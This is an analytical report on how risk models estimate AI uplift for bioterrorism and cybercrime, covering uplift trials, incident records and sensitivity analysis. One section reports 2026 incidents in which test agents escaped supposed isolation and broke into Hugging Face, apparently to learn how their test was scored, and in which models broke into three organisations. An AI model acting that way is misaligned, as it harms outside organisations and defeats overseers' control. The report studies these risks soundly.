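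This calculation counts some prior belief twice, because the 1.42 comes from a Bayesian model that already contains priors. Hong and colleagues describe those priors as "weakly informative", meaning that they only discourage extreme values. If they amounted to a belief centred on no effect, with a 90% range from 0.2 to 5 times, removing them would raise the combined estimate from 1.7 to 1.8. If the range were 0.44 to 2.3 times, a stronger prior than "weakly informative" suggests, removing them would raise the estimate to about 2.2. The proper solution is to put the modeller's prior into the trial's statistical model and run it again, which is possible because the team published its code.

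The modeller can also avoid the problem by using the planned main outcome, the ratio of 0.79, which involves no prior. Its interval is so wide that the trial's weight falls to 45%. The combined estimate is then 1.6, almost the same as before, but its 90% range is wider, from 0.8 to 3.2. Using the pooled result instead therefore mainly makes the modeller more confident.

Laboratory success is also only one input in a full risk model. If Righetti's value for STEM graduates rises by a factor of 1.7, from 1% to 1.7%, and nothing else changes, the yearly risk in his model rises from 0.16% to 0.18%. Applying the same factor to every group gives 0.28%, though the trial didn't include anyone with a doctorate. Both figures are far below the 1.1% in his AI scenario, and both still depend on his estimates of how many people would try, which no trial can test.

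### Planning trials and their thresholds

Laboratory trials take months, so developers more often test whether AI helps people write an attack plan. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists such a trial only for Anthropic. It omits a 2024 trial in which OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 100 participants. Gupta and colleagues include that trial in their table of earlier studies, and say most trials with models from 2023 and 2024 found no significant effect.

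Anthropic's trial is unusual because the company stated in numbers how much uplift would worry it. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the models' safety tests, describes giving groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that a score at least 5 times the control group's would create significant additional risk, while a score up to 2.8 times the control group's would be acceptable.

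The group without AI scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant made at least one mistake that would have ruined the plan. Anthropic decided that Opus 4 was close enough to the limit that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

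That caution was reasonable, because groups this small can't show whether the true uplift is above or below 2.8. Anthropic reports both the control score and the Opus 4 score with a range of plus or minus 13 points. If these are standard deviations among nine people per group, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If they are standard errors of the averages, it runs from 0.8 to 7.5.

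No AI system could have reached the upper threshold of 5 times the control group's score in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect plan would score only 4 times as high. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the scores with and without AI, it was out of reach too, since AI could add at most 0.75.

The thresholds are judgments. Anthropic says that written plans are a much weaker test than real attempts, and that it relies on a probabilistic model to relate uplift in such tests to uplift in the world. Such a trial compares a measured ratio with a limit from a risk model, which is only as well supported as the model's inputs.

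Trials with 2026 models also tested written work, not laboratory work. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes in the protocol, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, the graders found no plan that was both much better because of AI and likely to succeed.

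The figures of 4.3 and 6.6 are for two AI systems, but a risk model needs a comparison with people who have no AI. An unsigned wiki page, *claude mythos preview*, reports 11.6 mistakes for an internet-only group. If that is right, the newer system removed more than 60% of the critical mistakes. But fewer mistakes don't translate directly into a higher chance of success, because one remaining critical mistake can make an attempt fail.

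Anthropic has since moved towards thresholds that describe a capability in words. Its June 2026 system card, which *claude fable 5* reproduces, distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. Anthropic treats its model as having reached the first threshold but not the second, and says the second judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models. Such thresholds avoid false precision, but outsiders can't check them against a trial result as they can the 2.8 threshold.

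### A framework for deciding when uplift matters

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, published their framework in July 2026 because studies of uplift had defined novices, attacks and success too differently to be compared. It sets conditions a trial should meet before anyone sees the results. Participants must have a little relevant education but no completed degree in the field. Their plans must cover the main stages of an attack that could cause at least 100 casualties, or of smuggling nuclear material. Four tests then determine whether the AI system provides enough uplift to matter.

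The most important test compares people with and without AI on a series of expert ratings. A difference must be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and at least 10% of the rating scale. It must also appear both when people write a plan from scratch with AI and when they use AI to improve a plan they wrote without it. Two further tests are whether experts rate at least 10% of the AI's instructions as good as an expert teacher's, and whether the AI gave technical instructions for more than 70% of the plans. The last test is whether the finished plans are likely enough to work.

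Amazon's study collected usable plans from 527 participants for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts on the technology and experts on terrorist operations rated the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. The unreleased AI system met both conditions concerning its instructions for all four types of attack, but it met all four conditions only for radiological attacks. Amazon then changed the system's training and filters, and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

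For the last test, Gupta and colleagues take their cut-offs from historical cases. For instance, of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 23 led to its use, so the cut-off for delivering a biological weapon is 26%. The table compares these cut-offs with the ratings of AI-assisted plans. Each rating is the lower of the two expert groups' averages.

| Type of attack | Cut-off for delivery | Rated chance of delivery | Cut-off for mass casualties | Rated chance of mass casualties |
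|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| Nuclear (smuggling material) | 17% | 8% | not applicable | not applicable |

Using real plots gives the cut-offs a basis outside expert judgment, but it has the odd effect of setting them lowest where past attackers failed most often. A plan with a 23% chance of delivery passes easily if it is radiological and fails if it is chemical or biological. The radiological figure rests on three successes in 42 plots. No biological plot caused 100 casualties, so the 4% comes from four cases with at least ten casualties.

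Using the lower of the two groups' averages also matters. Technical experts gave biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while operations experts gave them 19.6%. The lower figure is below the 4% cut-off, but the average of the two, 11%, is well above it. Both groups were rating the chance that the whole plan would succeed, so they disagreed about the same quantity. This weakens the argument that the lower figure is the right one because an attack needs both the science and the logistics to work.

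The verdict would be hard to use in a risk calculation, because the framework measures gains in percentage points while the risk models multiply ratios. If AI raised the chance of delivery from 2% to 7%, the 5-point gain would be too small to count, but expected harm would be 3.5 times as high. A rise from 50% to 60% would count, although it would increase expected harm by only a fifth. The biological models deal with rare successes, so a cut-off in points can miss the changes that most affect expected harm.

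The framework's main strength is that it requires developers to choose their rules in advance and run a proper comparison. Anthropic's 2025 trial, for example, found a 38-point gain for Opus 4, which easily met the size requirement, but it didn't test whether AI improved existing plans. Neither trial shows that a plan would work. Gupta and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically carry out the plans, so the ratings are experts' projections. In a risk model, these ratings would be elicited inputs, even though they come from a controlled trial.

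### What incident records add to the cyber estimates

For cybercrime, the evidence comes from real attacks rather than trials. AI companies publish reports on customers they catch misusing their systems, and Murray and colleagues cite one from Anthropic among examples from 2025 of AI giving attackers meaningful help. The Google data that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed also include attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. These records are consistent with the direction of most of the SaferAI estimates. They are little help in estimating the size of the increase, since the same reports could appear whether AI had raised losses by 10% or tripled them.

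Companies can report only the misuse they detect. If a company caught 10% of the criminals on its platform one year and 20% the next, its count would double even if the number of criminals stayed the same. It can't detect criminals who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. Victims see the attack but usually can't tell whether AI helped to write the email or the malware.

Even a complete record of successful attacks wouldn't be enough to calculate uplift, because the calculation also requires the number of attempts made with and without AI. Suppose criminals made 1,000 attempts in a year and 100 succeeded, 30 of them with AI. If AI users made 300 of the attempts, their success rate was 10%, the same as everyone else's. If they made only 100, their success rate was 30%, compared with 8% for the others, a ratio of almost four. That ratio could also arise because skilled criminals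 took up AI first, and not because AI made them more successful.

Yearly totals can be used without knowing which attackers used AI, because they include every attack that investigators can trace. Ransomware payments illustrate how large an increase to look for. Estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts imply that late-2025 AI raises the chance of a successful attack from 6.4% to 10.3% and the share of victims who pay from 30% to 34%. If every ransomware group gained that much and nothing else changed, ransom payments would rise by about 80%, from the $813 million that Chainalysis recorded for 2024 to roughly $1.5 billion a year.

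Defences and victims' behaviour also change, however. If only 19% of victims paid, because of better backups or advice from the police, the total would remain at about $800 million even if attackers succeeded 1.6 times as often. A flat total could therefore accompany a real increase in successful attacks. A sharp rise would be just as hard to interpret, since it could come from a new gang or a newly discovered flaw in popular software.

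Totals are more useful for ruling out extreme estimates. If AI had multiplied ransoms by ten, defenders would have had to prevent nine tenths of them to keep the total flat, and such a large change in defences would show up in other evidence. Ordinary year-to-year changes could hide an uplift of 1.5 or 2, and several of the cyber estimates are about that size.

### AI agents that reached real systems

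In 2026, AI systems also attacked real organisations without any criminal asking them to. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

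These incidents have changed one published risk assessment. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in hacking tests. Because the ratings are words rather than numbers, readers can't tell how much the company's estimate rose.

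None of the misuse models accounts for such cases. Each multiplies by the number or willingness of human attackers, so its estimate is zero when nobody intends an attack. SaferAI's leak term could have covered these cases, but the modellers left it at zero. They were modelling misuse and mention loss of control over autonomous AI as a separate risk, so these cases were outside their scope. Adding up misuse estimates therefore can't give the total cyber risk from AI.

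Carlsmith's argument doesn't fit these incidents well either, because the 2026 cases involved systems being tested rather than deployed, and they caused far less damage than the $1 trillion he specifies. They could still change a reader's estimate of how hard it is to keep such systems under control, but the reader would have to judge how much more likely the incidents would be if control is hard than if it is easy.

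Statistics on accidents during testing could eventually be better than those on crime, because a developer decides when to run a test and can record every run, including those without incidents. Three incidents in 10,000 comparable runs, for example, would give a rate of 0.03% per run, with a standard 90% interval from about 0.01% to 0.08%. Companies would have to publish the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. They would also have to agree on whether to count tests or agents, since the break-in at Hugging Face could be recorded as one incident or about 700.

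## Whether authors report how far results depend on judged inputs

Trials and incident records have tested only a few of the judged inputs. For the rest, readers need to know how much the result would change if different people had supplied them. The table compares the information that five estimates include on this. It leaves out the Berkeley phishing paper because that paper has no headline number.

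| Model | Headline number | Kinds of input | Range given | Inputs varied one at a time | Whole sets of judgments replaced | Open to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber models, Murray and colleagues | $102 million a year (small-firm ransomware, before AI) | Mostly assumed and transferred; elicited for AI | Yes | Four broad factors | In one scenario of nine | One baseline published in full; code promised |
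| Worms, Halstead and Righetti | $1–10 billion a year added by AI | Elicited; transferred for damage | Yes | Shape of the curves | Yes, three sets | Data and code published |
| Bioterrorism, Righetti | 0.1% a year, 0.6% with AI, in the abstract; 0.15% and 1% in the full report | Mostly transferred and assumed | Yes | Alternatives listed for some inputs | Yes, by 11 reviewers | Values published, some reasons withheld |
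| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 0.3% a year, 1.5% with AI | Elicited | Spread of answers, in the follow-up survey | No steps to vary | In part, by the follow-up survey | No model to rerun |
| Carlsmith | 5% by 2070 | Assumed | Yes, about 0.1% to 40% | By users of the Analytica version | Yes, ten full sets | All values published |

All five models come with some kind of range, but the tests behind the ranges differ a lot. Carlsmith's argument contains no measured input, yet other people have tested its judgments more thoroughly than those of any other model here, partly because a reviewer can replace its six probabilities in an afternoon. The ransomware baseline has 22 inputs, and its authors publish one central value for each.

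Halstead and Righetti make a related argument for simple models. When a model has few parameters, readers can see which assumptions drive the result and try others. Each extra parameter adds a modelling choice that outsiders find hard to check, and errors in many parameters are likely to be correlated. They cite forecasting research in which simple models generally match or beat complex ones, especially when data are sparse.

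### Which factor drives the rise in risk

Murray and colleagues break down their own results in the most detail. They use one measure for the rise in risk and another for the uncertainty, and apply both to four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack.

The first measure is the Shapley value. The modeller switches the factors from their baseline values to their AI values one at a time, notes how much the total rises at each switch, and repeats this for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average rise from switching it, taken over all the orders.

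The order in which the factors are changed matters because they multiply. Suppose losses start at $10 million, and AI raises the number of attempts by half and doubles the chance of success. Changing attempts first adds $5 million, and then changing the chance of success adds $15 million. In the reverse order, each change adds $10 million. Averaged over the two orders, attempts contribute $7.5 million of the $20 million rise, or 37.5%, and the chance of success contributes 62.5%.

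SaferAI works in logarithms, which removes the dependence on order and leaves a simple formula:

share of a factor = ln(its mean with AI ÷ its baseline mean) ÷ the sum of the absolute values of these logarithms

The calculation uses absolute values because some factors fall. If success doubles and attempts drop by a fifth, success has a share of 76% and attempts have a share of −24%. The shares show how the change is divided among the factors but not how large it is, so a scenario in which AI hardly matters can produce shares as large as one in which it multiplies losses by ten.

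No factor matters most in all nine scenarios, and a factor that is crucial in one can be irrelevant or negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker is never the most important factor. The simulated experts explained that more attempts would attract the police and that attackers lack the infrastructure for them. Five steps affect the chance of success more than the rest: breaking in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, spreading through the network and causing the final damage.

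In a rough version of the calculation for ransomware against small firms, using the simulated experts' most likely values, the chance of success accounts for 56% of the rise with late-2025 AI, the number of groups for 21%, losses for 14% and attempts for 9%. The published version uses means, so its figures will differ.

A drawback of using means is that the simulated experts' narrower ranges alone can lower them. In the earlier example, this cut the mean number of groups by 23%. If the chance of success rose 1.6-fold in the same scenario and nothing else changed, the number of groups would get a share of −36%. A reader would conclude that AI deters criminals, although the number fell only because the two sources express doubt differently. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell at the late-2025 level, and Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the same effect.

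### How much fixing one factor would change

The second measure, Borgonovo's index, concerns uncertainty. The modeller plots the distribution of all the simulated results, then plots it again using only the rounds in which one factor had a particular value, such as 10 groups. The area between the two curves shows how much knowing that factor would change the estimate. The index is half the average area over all the factor's possible values. It is 0 if knowing the factor changes nothing and approaches 1 if the factor determines the result.

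Murray and colleagues found that fixing any one factor was not enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and they conclude that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. The finding does not establish this, because if one factor accounted for half the uncertainty and the other three shared the rest, fixing any single factor would still leave much of it unexplained.

The published ranges for the ransomware baseline allow a separate check with the lognormal rule of thumb, where r is a factor's 95th percentile divided by its 5th. The table's value for the nine attack steps is the sum of their (ln r)² values. The range for losses runs from the sum of the low ends of the ransom and the recovery cost to the sum of their high ends. The chance that a victim pays has no separate row because the ransom already includes it. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the simulated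 experts' ranges for late-2025 AI, using only the recovery cost for losses.

| Factor | Baseline range | (ln r)² | Share of spread | Range with late-2025 AI | Share of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1–40 | 13.6 | 52% | 4–58 | 27% |
| Attack steps | nine separate ranges | 6.2 | 24% | 0.4%–15% | 45% |
| Attempts per group | 75–500 | 3.6 | 14% | 71–588 | 16% |
| Losses per attack | $0.35–1.9 million | 2.9 | 11% | $0.28–1.8 million | 13% |

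This rough calculation treats every input as independent and lognormal. With the baseline ranges, the number of groups alone accounts for about half the uncertainty. Three of the nine steps (breaking in, running code and gaining administrator rights) account for nine tenths of the uncertainty that comes from the steps, because the modellers had the least information about them and gave them the widest ranges.

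The result looks quite different from "all contribute similarly", partly because Borgonovo's index compresses differences. If the inputs were independent and lognormal, shares of 52%, 24%, 14% and 11% would correspond to index values of about 0.32, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.11. The largest index value would be less than three times the smallest, even though the largest share is almost five times the smallest.

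The curves also differ. SaferAI's curve for quantities can't fall below zero. When it peaks at 10 groups, its 5th percentile is about 3 groups however far the upper end extends, so it can't reproduce the stated low value of 1. Replacing 1 with 3 in the formula cuts the groups' share to 35% and raises the steps' share to 32%, much closer to an even split.

It is also doubtful that the errors in the nine steps are independent. If the modellers misjudged small firms' defences in general, their estimates for all nine steps would be off in the same direction. In the extreme case of perfect correlation, the chance of success ranges from 0.1% to 43%, and the steps account for 64% of the spread instead of 24%.

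The indices cover nine scenarios at three levels of AI capability, and the ransomware baseline is one of these 27 cases. The simulated experts gave wider ranges for the steps and a narrower one for the number of groups, and the order of the two factors reversed (last column of the table). Their estimates for running malicious code, for example, ranged from 10% to 92%. A company deciding where to collect better data would choose differently depending on whose ranges it used.

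The share for losses may be too low in both columns. Murray and colleagues say that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses contribute much of the expected harm. Experts find it hard to account for such events when they give an ordinary range. The authors suggest modelling the tail separately, and note that some decision-makers would rather know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

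### Changing the people, the question or the structure

If every source had estimated ten times as many ransomware groups, both with and without AI, expected losses would be ten times higher, but every Shapley value and Borgonovo index would be the same. Both measures divide up a result the modellers already have, so they can't detect an error common to all the estimates behind it.

Neither measure shows how much the results depend on the choice of question. The experts estimated what criminals could do with an AI that solves certain puzzles, and they might have given quite different answers to a question about simulated company networks. The measures also can't show what would happen if more criminals joined in when attacks became easier, or if a partly successful attack also caused losses, because the model's structure is fixed and includes neither possibility.

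This limits a type of claim that SaferAI hopes to make. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of being 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI system passes a certain benchmark score. They believe that running simulations with a range for each input lets them state such conclusions with high confidence. But the simulation supports the 90% figure only if the experts, questions and formulas behind it are right. A second panel might be equally confident that damage will stay below $1 billion.

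The comparison between human and simulated experts comes closer to testing this condition because it replaces a whole set of answers in the ransomware scenario and reruns the model. The increase in total risk sometimes changed more than tenfold, which breaking down a single panel's result could not have shown.

The ranges changed too. With the human panel, a few very high results pull the mean above at least three quarters of the simulated results. The humans' upper tail also grew heavier as the imagined AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen criminals use such systems. The simulated experts' tails showed no such pattern, and their uncertainty was lowest for late-2025 AI. The two panels would therefore give very different estimates of the chance of an extreme loss, even after adjusting for the gap between their averages.

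Comparing the two panels doesn't test the baseline, the questions or the model structure, because both panels shared them. If the figure of ten groups or 200 attempts is badly wrong, replacing one panel's estimates with the other's won't reveal it. The comparison also covers only one scenario, and the gap could be larger or smaller in the other eight.

Halstead and Righetti ran the worm model with their own probabilities, with the experts' and with the superforecasters', and published all three sets of results side by side as part of their main results. The medians usually agree within a factor of ten. The three groups disagree much more about which attackers the risk comes from, which the totals alone don't show.

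They also tried both a lognormal and a beta curve for the uncertainty about each probability. The lognormal can produce values above 1, which the program cuts to 1, while the beta stays between 0 and 1. Switching curves typically changed the median damage by less than 20%, so for this model the choice of curve matters far less than who supplies the numbers.

Another way to check a model is to ask respondents for its final answer directly. Halstead and Righetti argue that if these direct estimates differ systematically from the model's, the respondents may disagree with the model's structure. The experts' direct answers about worms costing at least $10 billion implied a median of $2.4 billion in yearly damage without further AI progress, and the superforecasters' implied about $1 billion. Multiplying the model's probability for each group by its median loss of $12 billion gives $4.7 billion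 for the experts and $3.2 billion for the superforecasters. The direct estimates are lower, but the comparison is loose because they leave out smaller worms and use a different range for the damage.

The authors' range for the damage from a worm, which is their own judgment, stayed the same in all three versions of the worm model. This range accounts for about nine tenths of the spread for leading states, so the agreement between the three medians provides little evidence about the most uncertain number in the model.

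The 11 people who reviewed the bioterrorism model also replaced whole sets of values. Righetti's abstract mentions scenarios in which AI helps attackers discover new viruses and damages are higher. Those scenarios change what AI can do and don't show what other people would have estimated for the same AI system.

### What a short sensitivity report could look like

A modeller could report prior sensitivity in four lines: the result with the lowest set of judgments, with the highest set, with the panel's judgments pooled, and with one judged input replaced by the nearest measured value. The table does this for the worm model, assuming no further AI progress. Expected damage is based on a lognormal range of $1 billion to $150 billion per worm, with a mean of $39 billion.

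| Judgments used | Chance of an attack in a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest set: the authors | 4% | $1.6 billion |
| Highest set: median answers of 4 experts | 38% | $15 billion |
| Pooled panel: 4 experts and 13 superforecasters | 29% | $11 billion |
| Pooled panel, with leading states' willingness set to the historical rate | 22% | $9 billion |

The pooled figure is the average of the two groups' results, weighted by group size. A proper version would run the model once for each of the 17 respondents and report the lowest and highest results. That range would almost certainly be wider, because a group's median doesn't reflect its most extreme answers.

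The last line uses a historical rate of about 4% a year, based on the one data-damaging worm in 26 years that Halstead and Righetti attribute to a leading state. Using this rate lowers the experts' result from 38% to 12% but the superforecasters' only from 26% to 25%. Most of the experts' estimate therefore depends on one answer far above the historical rate. The superforecasters' estimate depends mainly on criminal teams and on states such as North Korea. No count of past worms supports their 90% estimate of criminal teams' willingness.

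These four lines are more informative to someone using the model than a more precise median. If a regulator had set a limit of $10 billion a year, the pooled panel's estimate for worms would be just above it, and replacing one input would bring the estimate below it. The regulator would know that the decision depends on the willingness of leading states, and could consult people who study those states before acting on the estimate.

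A similar line for the ransomware baseline could give the result of replacing the 80% chance that encryption succeeds with the 57% success rate that Sophos found for attempts to compromise backups. Estimated yearly losses would fall from $104 million to $74 million. The 57% measures only part of the encryption step, but the calculation shows how much the modellers' upward adjustment adds to the estimate.

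### Whether to require one

The most obvious objection to requiring a second panel is the time and money it would take. SaferAI's human panel needed weeks or months for a single scenario. Halstead and Righetti paid their respondents, and had already tested and revised the questions twice with a small group. A small research group that had to recruit a second panel for every model might publish fewer models, or none.

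It may also be impossible to recruit a second panel. The work requires people who understand both AI and the crime in question, and most of the specialists SaferAI approached did not take part. Half of the worm study's experts dropped out before its second round. A second panel drawn from the few specialists left might have less expertise, which could explain any disagreement with the first. Experts might also be less willing to take part if a table showed the lowest and highest of four answers, since colleagues could guess who gave them.

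Extreme results are also easy to misuse. A company that wants to release a system could quote the lowest result, and a campaigner who wants to stop the release could quote the highest. The SaferAI expert who gave the lowest answer may have overlooked the baseline, and reporting that expert's result separately would present a possible mistake as a considered opinion.

The cost objection applies to a second panel but hardly to the four lines above. SaferAI's simulation uses one expert's values in each round, so sorting the rounds by expert would give nine separate results for the ransomware scenario without consulting anyone again. Replacing one input takes a few minutes once the model exists. Outsiders can do this for the worm model because its data and code are public. SaferAI has said it will release its experts' reasons, its prompts and code, and a tool for exploring the results.

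Individual experts' results can be misused, but so can a single headline number, because the choice of panel affects it and readers can't see by how much. The worm study's baseline chance of an attack would have been 26% if it had surveyed only superforecasters and 38% if it had surveyed only experts. If a paper printed the pooled result first, followed by the extremes and the reasons each person gave, selective quotation would be easy to expose. Modellers who suspect a slip can ask the expert and note the correction, and they can label results by number to protect people's identities.

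SaferAI's argument for using numbers also supports disclosure. Murray and colleagues say that publishing specific estimates lets experts find exactly where they disagree, whereas words such as "significant" do not. Combining the estimates into one distribution mostly hides that disagreement, and readers can locate it only if they can see what result each expert's answers would give.

Modellers of biological risks have a better reason to withhold some information, because the arguments behind some probabilities could help an attacker. But they can still publish the result under each reviewer's values without the reasoning, and could ask a trusted outsider to confirm that the reasoning exists.

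A sensible requirement would therefore depend on how people use the model. Any published model could reasonably include the four lines, since the authors already have the answers needed to write them. A second, independent panel is worth convening when a company or regulator intends to act on the number and the first panel's estimates fall on both sides of the limit. If even the highest estimate is far below the limit, a second panel is less urgent, though the first panel's members could still share an error that only new people or a different question would reveal.
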